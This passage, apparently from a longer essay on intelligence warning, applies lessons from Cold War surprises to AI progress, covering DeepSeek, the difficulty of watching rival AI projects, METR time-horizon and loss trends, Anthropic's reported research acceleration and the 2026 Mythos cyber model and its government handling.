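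The estimate also said that the agencies were seeing "only a portion" of Iraq's efforts, because Iraq hid them so well. This was plausible, since Iraq had concealed a great deal before the Gulf War of 1991. But it made the judgement very hard to disprove, because analysts could take a failure to find weapons as a sign that Iraq was hiding them. Analysts could easily apply the same reasoning to a secretive AI laboratory that publishes nothing for six months.

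### DeepSeek

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI company, founded in 2023 and owned by a hedge fund called High-Flyer. It released a general model, V3, on 26 December 2024 and a second model, R1, on 20 January 2025. R1 works through a problem step by step before answering, and DeepSeek claimed that R1 beat OpenAI's comparable model, o1, on several tests. Within days DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in more than 120 countries. On 27 January the American chipmaker Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, as investors wondered whether AI developers would need so many chips.

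The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the 'DeepSeek Surprise'* argues that the signs were there for anyone who knew where to look. From 2023, glowing profiles in Chinese media described DeepSeek's plan to build artificial general intelligence and its new 1,950-square-metre office. Its home city, Hangzhou, also had China's largest programme of computing vouchers, which offered model developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year towards computing costs.

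Most of this would have been weak evidence at the time. Many Chinese start-ups had flattering press and large ambitions, offices of that size are common, and any developer in Hangzhou might have applied for the vouchers. The Cipher Brief acknowledges the benefit of hindsight, but it does not address how many other companies would have fitted the same description.

DeepSeek's own models were far better evidence. In May 2024 it released V2, which was so cheap to use that it set off a price war among Chinese AI companies. In November it released a preview of the reasoning model that became R1. Western analysts had been unable to test a Soviet bomb, but anyone could test these models, and DeepSeek published papers explaining how it had built them. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, had written about the company several times, and some Pentagon employees reportedly used DeepSeek's chatbot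 as early as the autumn of 2024.

Senior officials from both the Biden and the Trump administrations said they were surprised, and President Trump called DeepSeek's release a "wake-up call" for American industry. The Cipher Brief infers that the intelligence agencies had not warned them. That seems likely, but most of the agencies' reports are secret, and outsiders drew the same conclusion about Sputnik and were wrong. Unlike Eisenhower, who said he was not alarmed, the officials in 2025 said they were surprised.

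DeepSeek shocked politicians, and according to The Cipher Brief, it also surprised many of the leading American developers. The people with least reason to be surprised were those who had followed Chinese laboratories closely, because they could compare R1 with earlier models and see that it was not far from the general trend. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, a competitor of DeepSeek, wrote that January that V3 was an expected point on a curve of falling costs, which would mean it was not a capability jump.

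Policymakers were shocked because they had been relying on what Langan Riekhof and Lin describe as the belief that China could not produce advanced, globally competitive AI at scale. Someone who believed this had no particular reason to read a Chinese start-up's technical papers, and would have found R1 astonishing whatever the trend in costs.

### What DeepSeek really spent

A misleading cost figure added to the shock. Early news reports said that DeepSeek had built its model for less than $6 million, far below what American companies were thought to spend. The figure came from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, which multiplied 2.788 million hours of chip time by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. The report stated that this covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the cost of buying the chips.

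Within days of the market panic, SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware during its history. In September 2025 DeepSeek reported in *Nature* that turning V3 into R1 had cost a further $294,000, which again excluded most of the earlier work. Amodei put the cost of training Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Sonnet at a few tens of millions of dollars. DeepSeek was efficient, but the gap between final training runs, which is the fair comparison, was much smaller than the headlines implied. The Cipher Brief repeated DeepSeek's claim of far lower costs without these qualifications.

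The correction matters for warning because the two versions suggest different policies. If a start-up could match the frontier for $6 million, there would be almost no point in counting chips, since hundreds of organizations could afford to do the same. If it took a company with hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of hardware, analysts could at least draw up a fairly short list of candidates. The report containing the misleading figure also explained it, and had been public for a month before the panic. A competent warning analyst could have spared officials a good deal of confusion by pointing them to that explanation.

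### What this means for watching rivals

The surprise over DeepSeek resembled the one over the Soviet bomb. In both cases, Americans believed that a rival lacked an essential input, uranium in the 1940s and advanced chips in the 2020s, and that export controls would prolong the shortage. The shortages were real, but both rivals succeeded with what they had. They also benefited from knowing that the technology was possible. OpenAI had shown in September 2024 that training a model to reason at length worked very well, and DeepSeek released its own version four months later. Analysts should probably expect a follower to take less time than the leader did.

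Langan Riekhof and Lin list China as the perpetrator of the DeepSeek surprise, alongside Japan at Pearl Harbor. But DeepSeek was a private company that published its methods and gave away its models, and nothing in its behaviour suggests that it wanted to catch Washington off guard. There was no secret state decision for a spy to discover. An analyst would have had to judge how good the company's engineers were, which is more like picking investments than watching for war.

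Openness of this kind makes a rival much easier to watch, but analysts should not count on it. A company can stop releasing models at any time, or its government can tell it to stop, much as Soviet physicists stopped publishing. Outsiders would then lose their best evidence just when the models became most worth hiding, and would have to track chips, buildings and people instead.

It is also unclear what purpose a good warning about DeepSeek would have served, since there was no attack to prepare for. Officials could have checked whether their export controls still made sense and told investors and the public not to be surprised if a Chinese model caught up. Both would have been worth doing, but neither needed an exact date. It would have been enough to state in a short paper in the summer of 2024 that at least one Chinese laboratory was closer to the frontier than most people thought.

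### Can the United States and China see each other's progress?

Some strategists want to base deterrence, not just export policy, on the ability to watch a rival. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe what they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that tried to dominate the world through superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people in nearly every field, could expect its rivals to sabotage the project before it succeeded, with cyberattacks or even missiles. Knowing this, neither side would try. The scheme works only if each side can tell what the other is doing.

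Arnold doubts that they can, and makes four objections in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, August 2025).

The first is that the easiest things to watch are poor proxies for progress. Chips, computing power and data centres matter, but so do new algorithms, new architectures and better ways of learning from data, which satellites can't see. He warns that the United States might see China stockpiling chips and conclude that it was racing ahead, when it was preparing a national cloud computing service. Or it might miss a powerful new architecture altogether. His main evidence is DeepSeek, which he says developed R1 for considerably less than American models cost. The later figures weaken that example, but it still has some force because DeepSeek's methods did let it do more with its chips.

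Arnold's second objection is that if progress comes in sudden spurts, a laboratory might make a breakthrough and use it before a rival understood what was happening. He worries even more about the fear of such a breakthrough. A government that suspects its rival is close can wait for better information or attack at once, and each side knows that the other faces the same choice. That gives both a reason to attack early on poor evidence.

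Third, the work is dispersed. Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories developing frontier models in the United States, many of them spread over several sites, and a few more in allied countries. He thinks spying is easier for China, because American laboratories have lax security and operate in an open society. Chinese companies are harder to infiltrate, although they often release models openly, which helps the Americans. In 1998 the United States had one analyst regularly watching a single country's nuclear programme, so it is unclear who would watch this many laboratories.

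The last objection is that the spying itself could start a conflict. An agent inside a rival's laboratory can report on its progress or steal its methods, and the rival cannot know which he came to do. Each side would therefore try hard to keep the other's spies out, and might also spread false information to make itself look further behind. Ryan and Keeley give a Cold War example of this suspicion. When the lead scientist of the Soviet satellite programme remarked in 1956 that his country might not be ready in time, the CIA could not decide whether he was admitting to difficulties or trying to make the Americans relax.

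### The case that observation is good enough

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang anticipated some of this. By Arnold's account, they want states to watch the professional activities of a rival's AI scientists as well as its hardware, and they consider espionage against a large AI project relatively easy. They accept that states must learn to tell a threatening project from a data centre that only runs consumer products. They also concede that AI development may one day need less computing power and fewer large sites, but they expect AI to help with verification by then. Arnold replies that nobody has built such verification tools and that they may arrive too late.

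The best argument for relying on deterrence is that a state can miss some of the algorithms in a rival's laboratories as long as it notices an attempt at dominance. Such an attempt would be hard to hide if it took hundreds of thousands of chips, a power station's worth of electricity and most of the country's best researchers. The revised figures for DeepSeek support this argument, since even the most famous example of cheap AI came from a company with a great deal of hardware. Sputnik also supports it, because the CIA never knew the Soviets' schedule but correctly estimated what they could do.

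Tracking people has a less encouraging record. After 1945 Western intelligence services followed German scientists who had gone to work on the Soviet bomb, mainly by intercepting their letters home. Steury writes that the letters revealed where the scientists were but not how far they had got. Analysts needed to know their progress to make an estimate. If a dozen leading Chinese researchers stopped publishing and moved to the same city, American analysts would learn that something important was happening there, but perhaps little more.

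It is also hard to tell what an AI project is for. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe write in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of papers from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, that nuclear technology has its own observable infrastructure, while civilian and military AI are often identical. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to look into a country's economic and military secrets. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies agree to make military systems recognizable, for instance with special hardware or watermarks. That could work among allies, but a state secretly trying to dominate its rivals would have little reason to label its project.

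In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger is a long period in which states are unsure of each other's abilities and may miscalculate. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true. On this view, even partial observation is worth having if it corrects the worst mistakes. But partial observation can also create mistakes, as it did in Iraq.

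Whether observation is good enough depends on what a government plans to do with it. In 1995 the Americans acted on blurred photographs by sending diplomats to complain, which was sensible because a mistaken complaint would have done little harm. The complaint also taught India how to hide its preparations. A state that kept sabotaging its rival's data centres would reveal its methods much faster and do serious damage whenever it was wrong. Arnold wants both sides to track more measures of progress and agree on clear thresholds for action. More measures would help, but the agencies had plenty of reports about Iraq and were still wrong. Evidence about a rival's chips, buildings and researchers may well justify a review of export controls, but an attack would require evidence much closer to the Bitterfeld calcium.

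## What measurements of AI progress say about lead time

Mobilization could give NATO weeks of warning because outsiders could see it early, the Warsaw Pact needed it for a large attack, and it was unlikely to happen for any other reason. For comparable warning of a dangerous AI capability, some part of a developer's work would have to meet the same three conditions. Nothing outsiders can observe today meets all three, although some figures that developers collect about their own models come fairly close.

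### Chips, power and training runs

Data centres are necessary and visible early, but too routine to reveal much. They also show only part of what makes models better. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats a developer's overall progress as the product of the computing power it uses in training and "compute multipliers", the better algorithms and architectures that get more out of each chip. If a developer triples its computing power in a year while its researchers triple what each chip achieves, its effective computing power rises ninefold, but satellite pictures and electricity contracts reveal only the threefold increase in computing power.

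Between August and October 2026, staff from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic and concluded that its models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that they were confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. If they were right, an analyst who tracked only Anthropic's training compute would have missed it.

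Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, attributes more of the acceleration to chips, because researchers also need them to test ideas. He uses a formula in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45, with work by AI included in labour. Doubling research compute alone would speed up progress by 37%, and doubling labour alone by 46%. He argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to add research chips as AI made its staff more productive, and that this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. If he is right, chips are a better indicator than METR's finding implies. But outsiders would need to know how many chips were running experiments and how many were serving customers, and they cannot learn this from a photograph of the building.

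Efficiency gains further weaken the link between chip counts and AI abilities. Suppose better methods cut the computing power that a given ability requires by two-thirds each year. A model that takes 90,000 chips to train this year would take 30,000 next year and 10,000 the year after. Analysts could still use chip counts to help guess who will reach an ability first, but they would soon be unable to use them to rule anyone else out. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee who thinks that efficiency gains, rather than more computing power, are a very large part of the recent acceleration.

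The start of a large training run would be a better indicator than the building. The pseudonymous gw (2026) writes in *gw's Shortform* that outside estimates put the largest runs at three to four months, longer than the 40 to 50 days the agencies expected the Soviets to need in 1989. But developers do not usually announce the start of a run, and outsiders have no reliable way to detect it.

### What developers can measure before release

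In pretraining, the long first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Developers track its progress with *pretraining loss*, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen and is often expressed as *perplexity*. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that the company can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. Anthropic has the loss figure before release and before reinforcement learning, the later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. Pretraining loss is probably the closest available equivalent to mobilization.

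In November 2026 OpenAI published log-perplexity figures for 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, report that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. OpenAI's staff could have followed the acceleration as it happened, but outsiders learned of it about nine months after it began, when the company had already released some of the models concerned.

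The break may be less significant than a factor of seven suggests. According to gw, public information largely explains it: OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then applied two years of research at once to a model it finished around March. If so, the company was partly catching up, and the steep decline might not last.

Capability can also rise substantially with little change in loss. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149 and attributes much of the difference to reinforcement learning. An analyst who watched only loss would have had no sign that o3 was coming.

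In 2026 the measures disagreed in the opposite direction. OpenAI's perplexity broke its trend, but two indices of test performance, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's MCI, did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) summarizes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer output. Until researchers settle this, one measure could trigger an alarm at a warning service while the others do not.

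OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to adopt common limits based partly on loss. As Lorica notes, Anthropic replied that such a limit would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning instead. Any indicator that governments act on has this problem. India, for example, hid its nuclear test preparations better once it knew what American satellites could detect.

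### Task length and its errors

Tests of finished models measure capability more directly, but they come later. The best-known measure is METR's *time horizon*, which is how long a human expert needs to do the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. The model itself may finish them much faster.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages their successful times. It then runs a model six times on each task and fits a logistic curve, which we can write as:

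Probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that probability is one half. With invented values of h = 2 hours and β = 1, the model would have an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

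The horizon has grown quickly. Understanding AI, a newsletter, lists METR's estimates as 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon doubled twice in the last six months of that period. METR's first estimate, in March 2025, was that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but recent models have improved faster.

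The estimated pace of AI progress depends partly on the tasks used to measure it. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228, and the estimated doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89, although the models were the same. Two doublings take 218 days at the old rate and 178 at the new one. A government that needed six months, or about 183 days, to prepare for capabilities two doublings away would be ready in time under the old estimate but slightly late under the new one.

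Estimates for single models are even less certain. After the revision, the upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.3 times the central estimate, and METR had timed humans on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. In March METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake that had made the curves slightly too shallow and so exaggerated the 50% horizons of the strongest models. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few tasks that long.

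METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues add in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse where the work required judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations they produced useful.

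Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that such tests greatly overstate what AI can do in real work. He reports that, at 80% reliability, horizons inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times the figure from inside OpenAI and 41 times the figure from inside Google. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so if each takes four months, it could move an expected date by 20 months. The objection seems strongest for dangers that involve messy practical work, such as making a biological weapon. It is weaker for breaking into computers, where a model can often check whether an attempt has worked.

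The trend can also change. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later results, mainly over the following six months. Three measures had accelerated, and the best fit used separate straight lines for reasoning models and other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, had not accelerated, though it had little data from before the change.

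The three accelerating measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, so other abilities may not have sped up as much. Several curves also fitted nearly as well as the best one, and Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. A forecaster who extended the old trend in early 2024 would soon have overestimated lead time, and the old scores showed no sign of the coming change.

### How large a jump Mythos was

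The best-documented recent jump in AI progress is in the cyber abilities of Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected organizations in April 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can exploit known software flaws. It put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

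Some sceptics had found little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI traced part of the disagreement to tests of an earlier internal version of Mythos Preview, which was very close to GPT-5.5. Other tests were too easy to separate the two models. A government that had tested the early version would have underestimated the later one, despite having access to an unreleased model.

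The improvement in *finding* flaws is harder to judge. Twenty-one organizations reported 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, which is heavily audited software, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and reported four others that were not real. Epoch AI concluded that the model's main advantages were probably fewer mistaken reports and better identification of serious flaws.

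Outsiders had some notice of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes a notable jump in cyber ability with Claude Opus 4.6, two months before Mythos Preview. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the new model a step up in a field that was already improving rapidly. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz argues that Mythos was roughly on trend given its size and the time that had passed, but that the renewed ability to make models larger was effectively a break in the trend. An analyst who knew the size of Anthropic's next model might therefore have predicted the jump, but the company kept such details private.

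Even steady progress can cause a sudden increase in danger. *5 Takes on Mythos* calls this a threshold effect. A model that can carry out nine of the ten steps in an attack may do no damage, while a slightly better one gets into the network.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, objects to all claims about the size of jumps because AI ability, unlike temperature, has no scale on which every unit represents the same amount. Expressing a jump as months of earlier progress avoids some of this problem and gives officials the unit they need for planning. But the number of months still depends on which tests go into the index and where the trend line starts.

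### What inside data revealed about Anthropic

The clearest evidence that AI progress has accelerated comes from a company's internal data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on benchmark scores for unreleased models, computing figures and staff interviews. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR settled on "around twice" for well-specified tasks but would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration.

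Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that from public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and its pace did not otherwise change. The unreleased internal models made that argument hard to maintain. In April, Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* had called the evidence that Mythos was speeding up research "extremely limited".

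Readers still have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers advance faster. People who receive warnings from intelligence agencies are in a similar position, though agencies withhold evidence to protect their sources.

One leading indicator might be how much faster the company's own researchers are working. Cotra reasons that if overall progress doubled because of better software, compute multipliers must have been growing about two to three times as fast. In a simple model where labour and experimental computing matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast, the square of that figure. Because new ideas get harder to find, she estimates that the present figure is perhaps ten. Anthropic's staff informally reported about twelve. On this account, staff productivity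 rises a long way before overall progress doubles, so it could give early notice. But the estimates are rough, and Redwood Research thought that the company's staff survey mostly captured impressions.

Anthropic's acceleration may have a less alarming explanation. The pseudonymous nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short comments begun in 2024, that OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same only in late 2025. Each company sped up once, and Anthropic may simply have benefited from the same training method a year later. If so, progress might continue at the new rate. If AI's own contribution is the main cause, progress might keep accelerating, which would leave officials much less time. The public data are too sparse to rule out either explanation.

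Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, called the reported amount of acceleration from AI "very unexpected". The most bullish of them had previously given even odds that AI would be able to replace a company's best human researchers before 2029. After the report, all of them expected this in 2027. If full-time AI forecasters can move their dates that far after one report, a government should be wary of any plan that requires knowing the year.

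### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic had already decided how much acceleration should count as a warning. Under its safety policy, as Cotra summarizes it, the company must observe or expect progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. The cause must also plausibly be AI automating that research, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs.

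In its public risk report of August, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less sure in a private version, where it called an overall speedup of more than two plausible. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 from one of its indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models of 15 July was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

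In early November, Anthropic said in its S-1, the document a company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In the amended S-1 of 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models rather than its observations of current ones.

Counting expected progress was sensible, because a threshold that requires proof gives less lead time. But if METR's suspicion about July was right, nearly four months passed before the company declared the threshold met, and at recent rates the time horizon doubles about once in that time. And because a securities filing is written for investors, by Grabo's standard it was not yet a warning to officials.

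### How much time a trend would leave

Suppose that officials expect serious danger once a model can complete tasks that take an expert 48 hours, and that the best current model manages 12. The threshold is then two doublings away. Suppose also that hospitals and banks need six months to prepare. Both the threshold and the response time are invented, but the arithmetic is the same for any others:

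Lead time = (doublings remaining × doubling time) − months by which the next model is ahead of trend

The table uses doubling times of four months, which is close to recent estimates, and seven months, which is METR's original figure. The jumps are the low end, middle and high end of Epoch AI's estimate for Mythos Preview. That estimate comes from a different set of tests, so it is only an example of how large a jump can be.

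| Next model | Lead time, four-month doubling | Lead time, seven-month doubling |
|---|---|---|
| On trend | 8 months | 14 months |
| 3 months ahead | 5 months | 11 months |
| 7 months ahead | 1 month | 7 months |
| 13 months ahead | None: threshold passed 5 months ago | 1 month |

Without a jump, a six-month response is fast enough at either rate. After a seven-month jump, the response is five months too slow at the faster rate but still has a month to spare at the slower rate.

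An error in the starting point can shorten lead time as much as a jump can. If the best model's true horizon is 2.3 times the estimate, the upper limit METR gave for Claude Opus 4.5, the model is already 1.2 doublings further along. That cuts the lead time by 4.8 months at the faster rate and 8.4 at the slower, leaving 3.2 and 5.6 months, neither of which is enough. If progress doubled in speed, the original 8 and 14 months would shrink to 4 and 7.

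Officials can do little about the doubling time, but they can shorten the time needed to respond. If hospitals and banks could prepare in one month instead of six, they would gain five months that better measurement would not have given them. They would then be ready just in time, even after a seven-month jump at the faster rate.

### What trends cannot show

Forecasters cannot tell from a trend in general ability which danger will come next. Epoch AI could measure the jump in cyber ability because researchers had already built tests for it, but it did not publish its index until two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. If nobody has thought to test for a danger, there is no trend to extrapolate. Even in a field with many tests, those tests may become too easy just as the models become dangerous.

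*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn et al., 2025) recommends judging progress by long trends rather than individual releases, because many people found GPT-5 disappointing even though it was on trend. This is good advice for estimating the general pace, but a warning service also has to notice the occasional release that is far off the trend, which long-run averages can obscure.

Public trends also leave out the models that may matter most. METR publishes time horizons only for released models, needs at least one or two weeks to evaluate each, and skips some. In May 2026 its page still had no figures for GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.7, and METR warned there against treating the list as a complete record of the most capable models. Officials who relied on it would have estimated lead time from a level of capability that developers had already passed.

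## Capabilities found inside American companies in 2026

In 2026 American companies found several striking abilities in models they had not yet released. These cases test the idea that a domestic company, unlike an enemy, can simply tell the government what it has. In each case, a warning officer would want to know when the developer, the government and the public each learned of the ability, and what defenders did between those dates.

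### Mythos Preview

Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's hacking ability while working with the model. Anthropic (2026) gave this as the reason for Project Glasswing, which let selected organizations use the model to find and repair flaws in important software. The company announced the programme and the model together on 7 April. The programme's eleven partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. They must have agreed to take part before that day, so a few private defenders knew something before the public did.

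Government officials also knew about Mythos. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark confirmed that the company had briefed the Trump administration, according to Cyber Daily's *Anthropic co-founder confirms Trump admin was informed about Mythos AI model* (2026). A source close to the matter told Reuters that senior officials heard about the model's capabilities before its release, according to Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability* reports that Anthropic also briefed the British government. These accounts seem to come mostly from Anthropic or people close to it, and the company benefits from looking responsible.

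The Treasury meeting is better evidence, because the administration confirmed it. On 7 April, the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chairman Jerome Powell warned the heads of large American banks about Mythos and similar models. They could hardly have arranged this if they had first heard of the model that day. But the meeting doesn't seem to have been planned far ahead. Most of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for other meetings when they were invited, and Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said that Bessent "brought them over to the Treasury".

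JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend. JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic had named as a Glasswing partner, so it presumably knew more than the banks whose chiefs attended. Anthropic had chosen which defenders to tell, and the government then had to reach some of the others.

This was a real warning by Grabo's standard, because senior officials delivered it in person to people who could act on it, and those people knew they had been warned. The public learned of the meeting two days later from Bloomberg News.

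How much defenders could do with the warning depended on how long Anthropic held Mythos back. Reuters reported that about 40 technology companies would get access. According to Cyber Daily, Mythos had found thousands of major flaws by mid-April, and 99% of them still had no patch. That was only about a week after the announcement, so it doesn't show that defenders were slow, but it does show that fixing flaws takes longer than finding them. After the model finds a flaw, engineers have to confirm it, write a patch and get everyone who uses the software to install it.

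On 9 June Anthropic launched Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, according to its announcement *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). Its safeguards passed some requests to a weaker model. Defenders therefore had nine weeks from the April announcement, plus whatever time the partners had before it. That would be enough for a company that updates its software automatically, but it is well short of the six months that hospitals and banks needed in the previous section's hypothetical example.

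Nearly all of that lead time came after the public knew about Mythos. Most of it came from Anthropic's decision to restrict the release, and early notice to officials probably added little. A longer restriction would have helped more than a warning service that learned of Mythos a few weeks sooner, unless officials had used those weeks to prepare.

### The June withdrawal

Anthropic was also in a public dispute with the White House that spring. Bloomberg Government's editorial *Mythos Boosts the Risk of White House-Anthropic Spat* (24 April 2026) praised the company for withholding the model and briefing officials, but argued that the model made the dispute more dangerous. Bessent and Powell had acted on Anthropic's warning, even though officials can easily discount a warning from someone they are quarrelling with.

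In June the government intervened much more forcefully. *Washington Pulled the Plug on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models* (Paganini, 2026) reports that on 12 June Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter used export controls, which normally limit what companies may send abroad, to bar Anthropic from giving Fable 5 or its companion model, Mythos 5, to any foreign national. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff (Fortune, 2026).

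Anthropic switched off both models for every customer to make sure it complied. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented. Anthropic objected that the decision was not transparent or based on clear technical evidence. On 30 June, after an 18-day standoff, Lutnick wrote that the company no longer needed a licence to export the models, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

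The order was oddly timed for a response to a warning. Officials had known about this class of model for at least two months and could have used that time to set the conditions for a general release. Instead, they acted three days after the release and ten days after the executive order that created the voluntary review. They also chose a measure so broad that American customers lost access to the models too, presumably including some who were using them to defend their own systems.

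Officials may have learned something new and alarming in those three days. A government that finds a dangerous weakness in a model's safeguards has good reason not to publish it, so a lack of public evidence doesn't prove that it had none. But Anthropic disputed the evidence, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the order was a sensible precaution or a response to a false alarm. The quick reversal fits either explanation, because Anthropic might have fixed a real problem in 18 days, or officials might have decided that there had never been much of one.

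### Surprised, or warned without a plan?

Mythos may have taken the government by surprise. The hurried meeting in April and the abrupt order in June both look like the acts of officials who had not expected it. Alternatively, the company may have warned the government properly, and officials had no plan for using the warning. These explanations call for different remedies. Better ways of finding out what companies have, such as inspectors or compulsory reports, would help a government that was surprised, but they would not tell officials without a plan how to respond.

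The second reading fits the evidence better, especially for June. Officials might not have foreseen Mythos Preview, but by 12 June they had been discussing its abilities with bankers for two months. More information about the model would not have settled in advance whether they wanted foreigners to use it.

But the first reading is partly right about April, because a briefing can itself come as a surprise. In March the intelligence agencies had called AI a defining technology, which is much less specific than telling a bank that a model able to break into most software would exist within weeks. Mythos Preview was also about seven months ahead of the trend in cyber ability. A planner who had studied that trend carefully might have aimed to be ready by autumn, and would have been only half prepared when the model appeared.

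Anthropic's briefing was tactical warning in Jack Davis's broad sense, because it concerned one model. A strategic warning would have come in 2025, when somebody could have told the Treasury that such models were probably a year or two away and asked what it would want to do about them. The options could have included export controls, and lawyers would have had time to notice that an online service cannot easily sort its users by nationality.

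Outsiders may underestimate how much planning there was, because some of it could have been secret. In December, VandeHei (2026) reported in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, examined unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew and occasionally slowed them. He also reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several models. His sources are unnamed, and he does not say when this began, so the article is weak evidence about April. It suggests, though, that the government had a more developed routine by the end of the year.

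### Weaknesses in cryptography

Most internet encryption depends on calculations that are easy to do but extremely hard to reverse. RSA, one of the most widely used systems, relies on the difficulty of finding two large prime numbers from their product. A powerful enough quantum computer could reverse such calculations, so NIST, the American standards agency, has issued *post-quantum* standards that use different mathematics. Governments and companies were already moving to these standards when findings by AI models gave them a new reason to move faster.

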